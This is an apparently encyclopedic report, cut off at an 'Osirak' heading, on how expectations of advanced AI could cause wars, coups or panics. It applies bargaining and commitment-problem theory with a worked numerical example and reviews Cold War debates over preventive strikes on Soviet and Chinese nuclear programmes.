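# Catastrophes Caused by the Expectation of Advanced AI

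## What it means for an expectation about AI to cause a catastrophe

An anticipation-driven catastrophe is a large-scale harm that happens because people expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and that would have happened even if the AI never arrived. Governments, factions, investors or crowds cause the harm by acting on a forecast before the AI exists. Most writing on the dangers of AI instead concerns what AI systems might do, or what people might do with them.

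Suppose a government's intelligence service reports that a rival is a year away from building an AI system that can plan better than the government's own generals and design better weapons than its laboratories. Its advisers agree that no defence will hold once the system is running, so the government bombs the data centre where the rival is training it. The rival retaliates and a war begins. The war would be just as bad if the engineers' method had an unnoticed flaw and the system would never have worked. This case is hypothetical, but defence analysts now study versions of it.

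### What people expect

These forecasts concern two kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Definitions vary slightly. In a chapter of the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the American research organisation RAND, includes the capacity for autonomous self-improvement in his definition of AGI, because enthusiasts expect that capacity to produce explosive economic growth and transform armies.

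Governments fear the lead that advanced AI might give a rival more than they fear the technology itself. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. Mueller lists four capabilities that advocates of AGI say it could bring: military and cyber power that other states cannot defend against, defences that would hold even against a large nuclear strike, growth fast enough to redistribute power among states, and information-control tools that could reprogram an adversary's politics. Whether AGI could deliver any of these is disputed. James Fearon, another political scientist in the same collection, argues that a state with well-arranged nuclear forces would remain extremely hard to invade or coerce, regardless of AGI.

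### The counterfactual test

The definition sets two conditions. First, the expectation must have caused the harm, which it did not if the harm would still have happened without the belief and with everything else unchanged. Second, the harm must still have happened if people had held the same belief but there had been no advanced AI. The bombed data centre meets this second condition, because the system's failure would have been discovered only after the bombing.

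People tend to forget to check whether the belief about AI caused the catastrophe, and some cases depend on that check. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector to coerce it or weaken its economy. The attacks would destroy data centres, but the war would have had another cause, and most of the people killed would have died even if no one had held a view about AGI.

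A strike on a project that would have succeeded also counts as a catastrophe caused by expectation, though it is harder to classify because the danger was real. The system does not exist at the time of the attack, so nothing it could later have done contributes to the deaths. The attacker's expectation causes them, even if it is true. Calling the result a catastrophe leaves open whether the attacker was right to accept it as the lesser evil. A successful attack also destroys the project that would have shown whether the fear was sound, so a definition that depended on whether it was sound would often be impossible to apply.

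When a stock market crashes after a real product launch, the losses have to be divided by cause. Suppose a company releases an AI system, and shares in law firms and software companies fall by half within a week. If clients are cancelling contracts because the product already does the work, the resulting losses come from AI in use and fail the test. If investors are selling because of what they think the product's successors will do in five years, those losses pass, because a staged demonstration that fooled everybody would have caused the same fall. An actual crash would include both kinds of loss, and economists would probably argue for years about the proportions.

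One recent episode resembles the cases this report covers but is not one of them. On 18 September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot, apparently combining open sources with classified signals intelligence, misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard report, whose familiar format made the error look like ordinary intelligence.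 Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying material and called the operation off.

The account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and US Central Command did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). If the account is right, the incident fails the test because an AI error caused it. Without the chatbot, there would have been no false report and no boarding party. A human analyst might have made the same mistake, and the same belief could then have led to the interception without any AI. But that belief was about a ship's cargo, not about what AI would become. The case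 would be a true hybrid if the chatbot had wrongly reported that a rival was months from superintelligence and a government had bombed the rival's laboratory as a result, because an existing AI would have supplied the false expectation about future AI.

### Four routes to disaster

An expectation can cause a catastrophe in at least four ways. The most direct is an attack, in which a state strikes a rival's AI project while it still can. According to the bargaining model of war, the standard theory of why states fight when a deal would suit both better, the state attacks because its rival cannot credibly promise to show restraint after becoming strong. Some strategists propose a permanent threat of such strikes, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in the hope of deterring any bid for dominance.

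An expectation can also cause a catastrophe more slowly, through an arms race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn of an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage that later arrivals cannot fully overcome. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of such a race: a state may be overtaken by a rival, the race may set off a war, or humanity may lose control of the AI it produces. Only the war counts as a catastrophe caused by expectation, because two states can frighten each other into fighting over a technology that neither would ever have built. Losing control of an AI, or losing to a rival that has one, requires the AI to exist.

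The third route is a domestic seizure of power. A faction in an army, a ruling party or a company comes to believe that whoever is in charge when advanced AI arrives will stay in charge permanently, so it tries to take power before its opponents do. The last route is panic, in markets or among the public. Investors who expect AI to make their assets worthless try to sell before everyone else, or crowds who expect something worse attack the people they hold responsible.

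The underlying reasoning is much the same in each case. Somebody holds a belief about the future, thinks the time to do something about it is running out, and sees a gain in acting before others do. All three are necessary. Mueller gives an example of the belief without the time pressure. China's leaders might fully expect the Americans to reach AGI first but be content to let them, because they think China would be better at using the technology. Beijing would then have a reason to spy, but not to bomb the source of the secrets.

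### Preventive and preemptive attack

Analysts of war have long separated two reasons for striking first, and the difference matters a good deal for AI. *Striking First* (Mueller, Castillo, Morgan et al., 2006) gives the usual definitions. An attack is preemptive when the attacker believes that the enemy is about to attack and that it is better to strike first than second. The textbook case is Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967. A preventive attack responds to a more distant threat. The attacker expects the balance of power to worsen and would rather fight sooner than later. Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor at Osirak and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 were both preventive. The 2002 US National Security Strategy blurred the distinction by using "preemptive" for both kinds of attack.

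International law accepts a truly preemptive attack, made against an imminent threat, as self-defence, but usually rejects a preventive one, made against a more distant threat. According to *Striking First*, both are more appealing when the enemy's attack seems more certain and when striking first offers a greater advantage over waiting. If the threat is imminent, the doubt is mostly about intelligence, such as whether the enemy's tanks are really going to move. Better intelligence helps less with a distant threat, because much could still change and the enemy may not have decided what to do.

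Bombing a laboratory to stop it building AGI is a preventive attack on almost any reading, since the half-built system is not about to attack anyone. In a later chapter, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller defines the term loosely enough to include cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as open warfare. Preventive motives can also lead to preemptive attacks. If the leading state thinks its rival is about to bomb its data centres, it may attack the rival's missiles first. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same volume, warns that a state which believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike before the deterrent is gone.

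### Why belief counts for more than fact

None of these routes depends on what AGI will actually be able to do. Mueller's central argument is that decision-makers' "beliefs and expectations" about how fast the world is approaching AGI, and what will follow from reaching it, matter more for deterrence and stability than the actual speed and consequences. He therefore defines the preventive attack to worry about as one meant to halt a rival's "real or imagined progress".

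Drawing on deterrence theory, Mueller argues that two things must happen for the AI race to cause a war that would not otherwise have occurred. Leaders must acquire a motive to use force, and deterrence must then fail, meaning they decide that force is a good idea given the losses they expect from using it and what they expect to happen if they hold back. Both steps depend on what leaders believe, so the true capability of the rival's AI matters only through their estimate of it. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders found the status quo so hopeless that they launched a disastrous war. He can imagine China's leaders feeling something similar if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

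Fearon makes a strong case that AGI could not disarm a nuclear power, and he may well be right. But his argument can't protect anyone unless the people who control the missiles accept it. Rendall and colleagues are more alarmed than Fearon to begin with, but they reach the same conclusion, that even unjustified fears of a disarming first strike might make states quick to launch in a crisis.

The same argument implies that leaders will not attack over a danger they do not believe in, even if it is real. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would hinder preparation for it but also make preventive war less likely. Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the main danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have come. She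 argues that a faster and more open race might be safer because it would remove this uncertainty. If she is right, expectations will become accurate once there is enough evidence, and Mueller's point applies most strongly to the years before that. All of these claims are inferences from theory and older crises.

Expectations can also change the thing they are about, so classifying them as true or false is not enough. The invasion of Iraq is a fairly clear case of a false expectation. The American government justified the war largely by the weapons stockpiles it expected to find, which were not there, though how far the weapons were the real motive is disputed. A self-fulfilling expectation leads people to act in ways that make it come true. In a bank run, for example, depositors ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect others to do the same.

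The expectation of an AI race could be partly self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But in 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If China responds by racing too, the belief in a race will have come true partly because Washington held it. Forecasts about the technology are less self-fulfilling, since believing in a method cannot make it work. Even so, Mueller notes that AI companies have strong incentives to talk up what AGI will do, because this attracts investment, which buys the computers that may bring AGI nearer.

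### How much of the expected AI has already arrived

By late 2026, it is no longer clear what it means for a catastrophe to happen "before powerful AI exists", a phrase that could have described this whole subject ten years ago. AI agents now play a crucial part in building new AI, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably an early stage of an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few researchers maintain that it is already here. Mueller, writing in September 2025, did not expect it before the 2030s.

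The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that American defence and intelligence agencies had spent billions on military uses of AI. Little of that work had anticipated the capabilities of Anthropic's model Mythos and its counterparts, or the prospect that China might be months away from powerful and cheaper versions. One worry was that such models would make it much easier for China to get into American communications networks. That worry was based partly on what existing models could do and partly on the expectation that China would soon have its own.

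The counterfactual test should therefore keep every system that exists on the day of the decision and assume only that no new ones will follow. A government that attacks a rival's servers because a model running on them broke into its power grid last week is responding to present AI, and would do the same if all progress stopped tomorrow. A government that attacks because the model's successor might be able to find its submarines is acting on an expectation. Most leaders would have both reasons, and the question is then whether fear of the existing model would have been enough by itself. That can be very hard to judge, even for the people making the decision. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is difficult to count. Measurements of what it can do are also imprecise and often wrong, so two governments looking at the same data centre could honestly disagree about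 whether it already contains the AI they fear.

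## Why an expected shift in power can make war look rational

A government that expects a rival to grow much stronger could bargain instead of attacking. Both sides know that a war would kill people and destroy wealth. In principle, they could avoid those losses by agreeing now to whatever division of territory or influence the fighting would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) took the central puzzle about war to be that wars keep happening even though they are destructive.

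Fearon gives the example of two states dividing $100. Each can spend $20 to go to war, with an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth an average of $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, suppose that state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and that the war would cost A and B a and b respectively, as shares of the disputed prize. Both then do better with any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists whenever fighting is costly, provided that leaders do not seek risk and the prize is divisible.

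Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that a deal is possible even when the prize can't be divided. Two states that both want the same island could draw lots for it, with odds that match their chances of winning a war, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the island.

An explanation of war between rational states must therefore show what kept them from a settlement that both would have preferred, not just that one of them expected to gain by fighting. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why states might fail to settle. One is that leaders have private information about their own forces and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. If each of the two states in the example is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Sharing what they know honestly would remove the disagreement, but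 a state that reveals its war plan may spoil it, and almost any state gets a better bargain by seeming stronger than it is.

### The promise a rising state cannot make

Fearon's other candidate explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides, but one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. This problem can cause war even between states that agree exactly on how strong each is and fully understand each other's motives. The rising state would willingly promise future restraint in return for peace now, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise, and once it is stronger it will have a strong incentive to ask for more.

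In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack even if it never expects an invasion, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger. He explains the 1991 Gulf War partly in this way. If Iraq had controlled Saudi oil as well as Kuwait's, it would not have invaded the United States, but it could have charged Americans much more for oil. A government could therefore have reason to attack a rival if it expects that superintelligence would let the rival dictate terms, even if it doesn't expect the rival to use superintelligence to attack it.

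*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's mechanisms to a period of very fast AI progress, gives a reason to think that promises between states would be especially unreliable at such a time. States mostly keep promises because they will deal with each other again, and others can then punish a state that cheated. Rivals might be unable to punish a state that was far enough ahead in AI. Expecting this, they might conclude that they had no better option than to fight while they still could.

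Powell put the commitment problem in a more general form. Two actors divide a flow of benefits in each period, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Either can use force to lock in an expected share of the flow, but fighting destroys some of it, and the amount each could lock in changes over time. An actor that is weak now but will be strong later has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival could lock in now by fighting. It can offer today's benefits and promise a share of future ones, but the promise is believable only if it leaves the actor making it with at least as much as that actor could later take by force. If today's benefits and the believable part of the promise add up to less than the rival could lock in now, the rival fights.

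According to Powell, bargaining fails when the rising side's power grows within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides together could secure by force. He finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, where those in power cannot trust whoever will hold power later.

A concession can also shift the balance of power. A state might give up a strategic ridge if it knew the demands would stop there, but gaining the ridge makes its rival stronger and the next demand harder to refuse. A government that tried to settle a dispute by handing over advanced chips could face the same problem.

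### A worked example

An illustration with invented numbers shows how large a shift has to be. Two states, A and B, divide a pie worth 1 every year. B is rising and makes the offers. If they fight, the winner takes every future pie for good. A would win now with probability p1 and later with probability p2, and a war would cost A an amount c in every year from then on. A pie next year is worth d times as much as a pie today. Fighting now is therefore worth this much to A:

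(p1 − c) / (1 − d)

If A keeps the peace, the most that B can give it this year is the whole pie, worth 1. From next year B will offer A only what A could get by fighting then, which is p2 − c a year, or nothing if that figure is negative. The best peace available to A is worth:

1 + d × max(0, p2 − c) / (1 − d)

If p1 is 0.5, c is 0.2 and d is 0.9, fighting now is worth 3. A's choice then depends on the chance of winning it expects to have later.

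| A's later chance of winning (p2) | Value of the best peace | Value of fighting now | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.70 | 3 | Peace |
| 0.45 | 3.25 | 3 | Peace |
| 0.40 | 2.80 | 3 | War |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 3 | War |

To keep A from fighting, B has to offer A a peace worth at least 3. If p2 is 0.45, A's share of future pies is worth 2.25, and B can make up the remaining 0.75 with three quarters of this year's pie. If p2 is 0.2, A's share of future pies is worth nothing, so B would have to give A three pies this year, but B has only one.

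Both sides would gain if B could bind itself to keep a promise. A permanent 0.3 a year would be worth as much to A as fighting, and it would leave B with 0.7 a year. If B would also lose 0.2 a year from the war, it could expect only 0.3 a year from fighting. But by next year A's threat to fight would be worth nothing, and B would have no reason to keep giving A its share.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Suppose that A's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2 over four years, passing through 0.43, 0.35 and 0.26. A ends up just as weak as it would after a sudden drop, but it never fights, because B can use each year's pie to compensate A for its loss. On this theory, a sudden leap in AI would therefore be more dangerous than a gradual advance to the same level.

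The tipping point in the table is a p2 of about 0.42, which is a surprisingly small fall, and it depends heavily on who makes the offers. The example follows Fearon's model in assuming that B makes them all. In that model, war follows if d × r2 − r1 is greater than c × (1 − d)², where r1 and r2 are the rising state's earlier and later chances of winning and c is the one-off cost of war to the declining state. Powell lets the declining state make the offers instead, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If A made the offers in the example, and war cost B 0.2 a year too, A would keep the peace unless its later chance of winning fell to about 0.02. Real bargaining presumably lies between these extremes, but the theory does not determine where.

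Now suppose A thinks there is a probability q that its chance of winning will fall to 0.2 next year, and otherwise expects it to stay at 0.5. Peace is then worth 1 + 2.7 × (1 − q), and A fights once q exceeds about 0.26. At a q of 0.3, A goes to war even though it thinks there is a 70% chance that nothing will change. If that estimate is accurate, seven in ten such wars are fought to prevent a shift that would never have come. A's choice depends on what it believes, so war is just as rational for A if it has misjudged the progress of a rival's laboratory.

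If the cost of war, c, is at least 0.5, as it surely would be in a nuclear war, fighting is worth zero or less and A never fights, whatever it expects. (With these numbers, A already stops at 0.4.) This is the model's best reason to expect calm between nuclear powers, but it assumes that the worst possible peace is worth zero. Leaders who expected a rival's AI to end their country's independence, or kill its people, would give such a peace a negative value. If they valued that future at −0.5 a year, peace would be worth −3.5, and A would fight unless c reached 0.85.

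In Powell's model, which includes the cost of arming, war can also look preferable to peace when no shift in power is expected. A state that can deter its rival only by spending ruinous amounts on arms indefinitely may prefer to fight one war. President Eisenhower raised this possibility about the Soviet Union in a 1953 letter.

### When the rival's programme is hidden

In the worked example, B's strength simply grows. But Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If A can see everything that B does, B knows that a weapons programme would bring an attack before it was finished. B therefore never starts one, and the threat of preventive war keeps the peace. The threat works because military investments take time to add to a state's strength, and the other side can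 attack in the meantime, as the political scientist David Lake explained in his response to Debs and Monteiro on the blog The Duck of Minerva.

This arrangement fails if B can build in secret. If A never attacked without proof, B could finish the weapon before A found out. Knowing this, A may attack on inconclusive evidence. Even a rational government can therefore start a war over a programme that does not exist. B may be unable to prevent this, because a state with a secret project would issue the same denials as a state without one. The probability q in the worked example would come from a guess based on such inconclusive evidence.

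Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe also modelled the link between new weapons and war in *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) and *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). Burdette and Demelash draw on this literature in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and judge war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. They think an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one. The worked example suggests one reason why. A state that already has AGI and expects its rival to catch up is the declining side, and if AGI has made it stronger in the meantime, it may expect to win with few losses.

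According to another post on The Duck of Minerva, a patient declining state can also avoid war by bribing the rising state not to arm. It can do so at a discount, because the rising state also saves what it would have spent on weapons. This fails only when the bribe would leave the declining state with less than it could get from war.

Whether better information would make an AI race safer depends on whether the rising state, B, can and will give up what is making it stronger. Sarah Kreps's hope that more openness would make the race safer fits Debs and Monteiro's model, in which B sees the danger and gives up its programme. It fits Powell's model less well. If the shift comes from something B cannot or will not give up, such as general economic growth, better information only makes its rival, A, more certain that the shift is coming. Powell notes that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming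 more certain of Hitler's aims. AI is an awkward case because the same systems might drive both a country's economy and its army, and a government that would give up a weapon may refuse to give up economic growth.

### When each side fears that the other will strike first

B can follow A's reasoning too, and may decide to attack A's forces before A acts. Such a preemptive attack can happen even if neither government wants a war. The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960).

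Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, or because he thinks the householder expects him to, and so on without end. A small fear on each side seems certain to grow as each man considers the other's fear. Schelling tried to find out whether it would if both men were calculating rationally.

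He gives peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If each side is sure the other will wait, both wait. He then adds a known probability P that the other side will attack when it should not, through madness, accident or a mistake. With P at 0.2, a side that trusts its own restraint expects 0.7 from waiting (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5) and 0.4 from attacking (0.8 × 0.5), so it waits. With P at 0.8, it expects −0.2 from waiting and 0.1 from attacking, so it attacks. The two choices have equal value when P is 0.5 or, in general, 1 minus the value of a successful surprise attack.

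Fears about the other side's fears make no difference to whether either side attacks. If P is 0.2 on both sides, each can see that the other has too little reason to attack, and each knows that the other can see this, so neither has anything further to fear. If P is above the tipping point for even one side, both attack at once, regardless of any fear of fear. Fearon reports that Powell reached a similar conclusion in 1989, arguing that no spiral of this kind arises between rational adversaries.

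Schelling got the spiral back by changing his assumption about how people respond. A frightened man becomes more likely to shoot, rather than deliberately choosing between shooting and waiting. The other man sees this and becomes more frightened, which frightens the first man further. Something similar happens to calm and rational governments that depend on imperfect warning systems. A government that fears a surprise attack will tell its officers to react to weaker signals. They will then miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false alarms. This increases the rival's risk of being attacked by mistake, which gives it reason to do the same.

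Each side's fear of the other can compound, as an invented example shows. Suppose each side starts with a 5% chance of attacking by mistake, then adds half of whatever chance it sees of the other attacking. A responds to B's 5% by rising to 7.5%, B then rises to 8.75%, and A to about 9.4%. Both eventually settle at 10%, twice the original chance. If each side instead adds nine tenths of what it sees, they settle at 50%, and if each adds all of it, the chances keep rising without settling.

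Expectations about AI could create the initial few per cent chance of an attack. If B knows that A is considering a preventive attack on B's laboratories, B has reason to put its forces on alert. Seeing the alert gives A a more urgent reason to attack. Schelling's analysis suggests that a state may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

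Powell treats a first-strike advantage as a commitment problem like the others, since a state that waits gives its opponent the advantage. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves. He observes that European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first, but even they did not reason that one side would attack whatever happened, and they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other disputes harder to settle. His argument from 1914 is weaker for a technology that is still changing, because nobody will have lived in peace with it for long.

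### Objections to the rationalist models

Leaders do not calculate discount factors, and critics have long complained that models like these leave out anger, pride and error. Fearon accepts that irrationality matters but thinks nobody can measure its effect without first knowing what rational states would do. He adds that working that out can make irrationality look more important. If private information about military strength were a major cause of war, rational leaders would lower their estimate of their own chances whenever an opponent refused to back down, but he knew of no clear case of a leader doing so.

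Bargaining theory implies that certainty about an opponent should make war less likely. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub agrees when the evidence justifies the certainty, but argues that leaders and advisers often claim more precision than they have, especially when they exclude diplomats from the process or have never seen combat. This unjustified certainty can make war more likely. In the worked example, a government whose evidence supports a q of 0.15 ought to keep the peace. If its advisers report 0.6 instead, it will attack, even though it reasons correctly from that estimate.

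Scholars disagree about how far such errors are needed to explain actual wars. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) reject the widespread view that misperception caused the 2003 invasion, and argue that their model of hidden programmes can explain it. This dispute matters less for the danger from AI than it might seem, because a government could bomb a laboratory whether it reasons rationally from poor evidence or irrationally from good evidence.

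The models also treat each state as one person. Fearon does not deny the importance of cases where a leader enjoys the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, but he sets them aside. Powell shows how a split government can fight when a united one would not. If victory would help the ruling faction stay in office, the faction may prefer a large share of what remains after a war to a small share of a richer country at peace. Its opponents at home would be better off paying it to keep the peace, but they cannot credibly promise to continue paying once they are in power.

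Another objection is that no world government has ever existed to enforce promises, so the lack of one cannot explain why some rivals fight and most do not. Fearon concedes this, but replies that the models show which further facts to look for, such as the size of the expected shift and the cost of war. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that the rest is partly chance. Explaining a particular war, on his view, is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Jack Levy, a political scientist whom Fearon cites, thinks that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war by themselves.

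Anyone who uses the theory to forecast must therefore supply their own numbers, and these vary. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from Fearon's two mechanisms and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash cite the same Fearon article but reach their much lower estimate.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that existing models of commitment problems did not explain how fighting could solve the problem, short of destroying one of the states. The worked example assumes that the winner keeps every future pie, so the question does not arise there. An attack on a data centre would not give the attacker that lasting gain, because the rival would keep its engineers and most of its money. If the rival rebuilt in three years, the attacker would face the same choice again, and the rival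 would have a new reason to hide its work.

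## What the history of preventive attack shows

Several times since 1945, governments have considered a preventive attack to stop a rival from building nuclear weapons, and sometimes they have attacked. Each decision depended on forecasts of what the rival would soon be able to build and what it would then do. Officials have often been roughly right about a rival's capabilities but badly wrong about how it would act, though in Iraq in 2003 they were wrong about capabilities too.

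### The American debate over the Soviet Union

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. Few people expected the monopoly to last, and some prominent people wanted to use it before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He thought Stalin would give way but was prepared to fight if he did not, which Russell admitted in a 1959 interview after earlier denials. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and design the American bomb, thought war was coming anyway and favoured attacking at once. According to his obituary in Life magazine, he asked why anyone who would bomb the Russians tomorrow would not do it today.

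Gentile, a military historian, writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread among American planners. Leaders were often cryptic about it because it violated a national ideal of never striking first. Those who spoke plainly got into trouble. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, gave a speech calling for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned it. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

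An attack was far from certain to work. In May 1949 a committee set up by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that atomic raids on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, but too few troops in Europe to stop the Soviet army.

Paul Nitze, the State Department's chief planner, led the team that drafted NSC 68, the 1950 paper that shaped American strategy for the early Cold War. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography, Nitze thought war considerably more likely than he had the previous autumn. His team expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to seriously damage the United States in a surprise attack. The drafters still rejected preventive war and recommended rapid rearmament instead. They doubted that bombing would make the Soviet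 government surrender or keep its army out of the rest of Eurasia, and they thought many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant.

The idea came back under Eisenhower. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat. The Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected on principle. In August Eisenhower told reporters he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war, and late that year his administration rejected it in its basic security policy.

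The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that thinking about preventive war had been surprisingly common in the American government. The asset was the American nuclear lead, which lost value as the Soviet arsenal grew. On his account, fear of losing that lead influenced policy, even though no president started a war over it. Officials were cautious about widening the Korean War while the United States was still rearming. By 1953, rearmament had given them a large advantage, and they were more willing to threaten escalation.

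NSC 68's forecast of the Soviet arsenal was fairly accurate, since later estimates give about 150 bombs for 1954. Von Neumann's forecast of war was wrong. The Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons but never used one against the United States. His defenders could answer that both countries were lucky, especially in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that the absence of a nuclear war doesn't show how likely one was. But the United States would have had to start a war in 1950 to prevent one that might never have happened.

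### The plans against China's bomb

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified files to trace how President Kennedy's administration, and then Lyndon Johnson's, planned attacks on China's nuclear programme. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president considered a nuclear China "intolerable". Kennedy also wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities.

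Bundy became the main official pursuing the idea, and he found allies. Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, thought Washington and Moscow could together force China to stop. General Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, asked for American transport and technical help for a commando raid. Kennedy wanted to know whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down.

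The military was less enthusiastic. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent a list of options ranging from propaganda to a tactical nuclear weapon, but their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force "unrealistic". He pointed out that even if force made China sign a treaty banning nuclear tests, nothing guaranteed that China would keep to it. He thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether China gave in or the fighting escalated. Harriman raised the subject in Moscow that July, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. Khrushchev thought people without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest, and he expected China to become more restrained once it had the bomb.

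Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, was the first person on the civilian side to analyse what a Chinese bomb would change and what a preventive attack would achieve. In 1963 he concluded that the bomb would not alter "the real relations of power" in Asia, because American forces could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he compared four kinds of attack: American bombing, bombing by Taiwan, sabotage by agents inside China, and a parachute drop of Taiwanese saboteurs. He warned that planners might not know all the targets, that China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences, and that it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He thought an attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years.

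On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that letting China test a nuclear weapon was better than attacking it without provocation, and he agreed the same day. They left open the options of a strike if war broke out for other reasons and of another approach to Moscow, which again failed. Burr and Richelson think the president's wish to avoid a wider war in Asia mattered most. Johnson was also weeks away from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate.

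American intelligence had meanwhile misjudged the programme. Satellite photographs from August 1964 showed a test tower at Lop Nur in western China, yet CIA analysts did not expect a test before the end of the year. They assumed the bomb would use plutonium, and thought the one reactor they had identified, at Baotou, could not have made enough. China exploded a uranium bomb on 16 October. The uranium plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts had described as behind schedule, had been producing suitable material since January. The supposed reactor at Baotou was a fuel component plant, and China was building its plutonium reactor elsewhere. A commando raid on Baotou alone, the simplest operation that Robert Johnson considered, would probably not have affected the first bomb.

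China's bomb arrived sooner than the analysts expected and did much less harm than Kennedy feared. China behaved cautiously, as the State Department had predicted. It did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s, though in 1965 naval intelligence thought it was only a few years from launching them, and navy officials proposed sinking the first such submarine on its maiden voyage. The fear that other countries would follow China had more substance. India, which had worried about a Chinese bomb from the start, tested a nuclear device in 1974. Burr and Richelson nonetheless judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

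### Osirak

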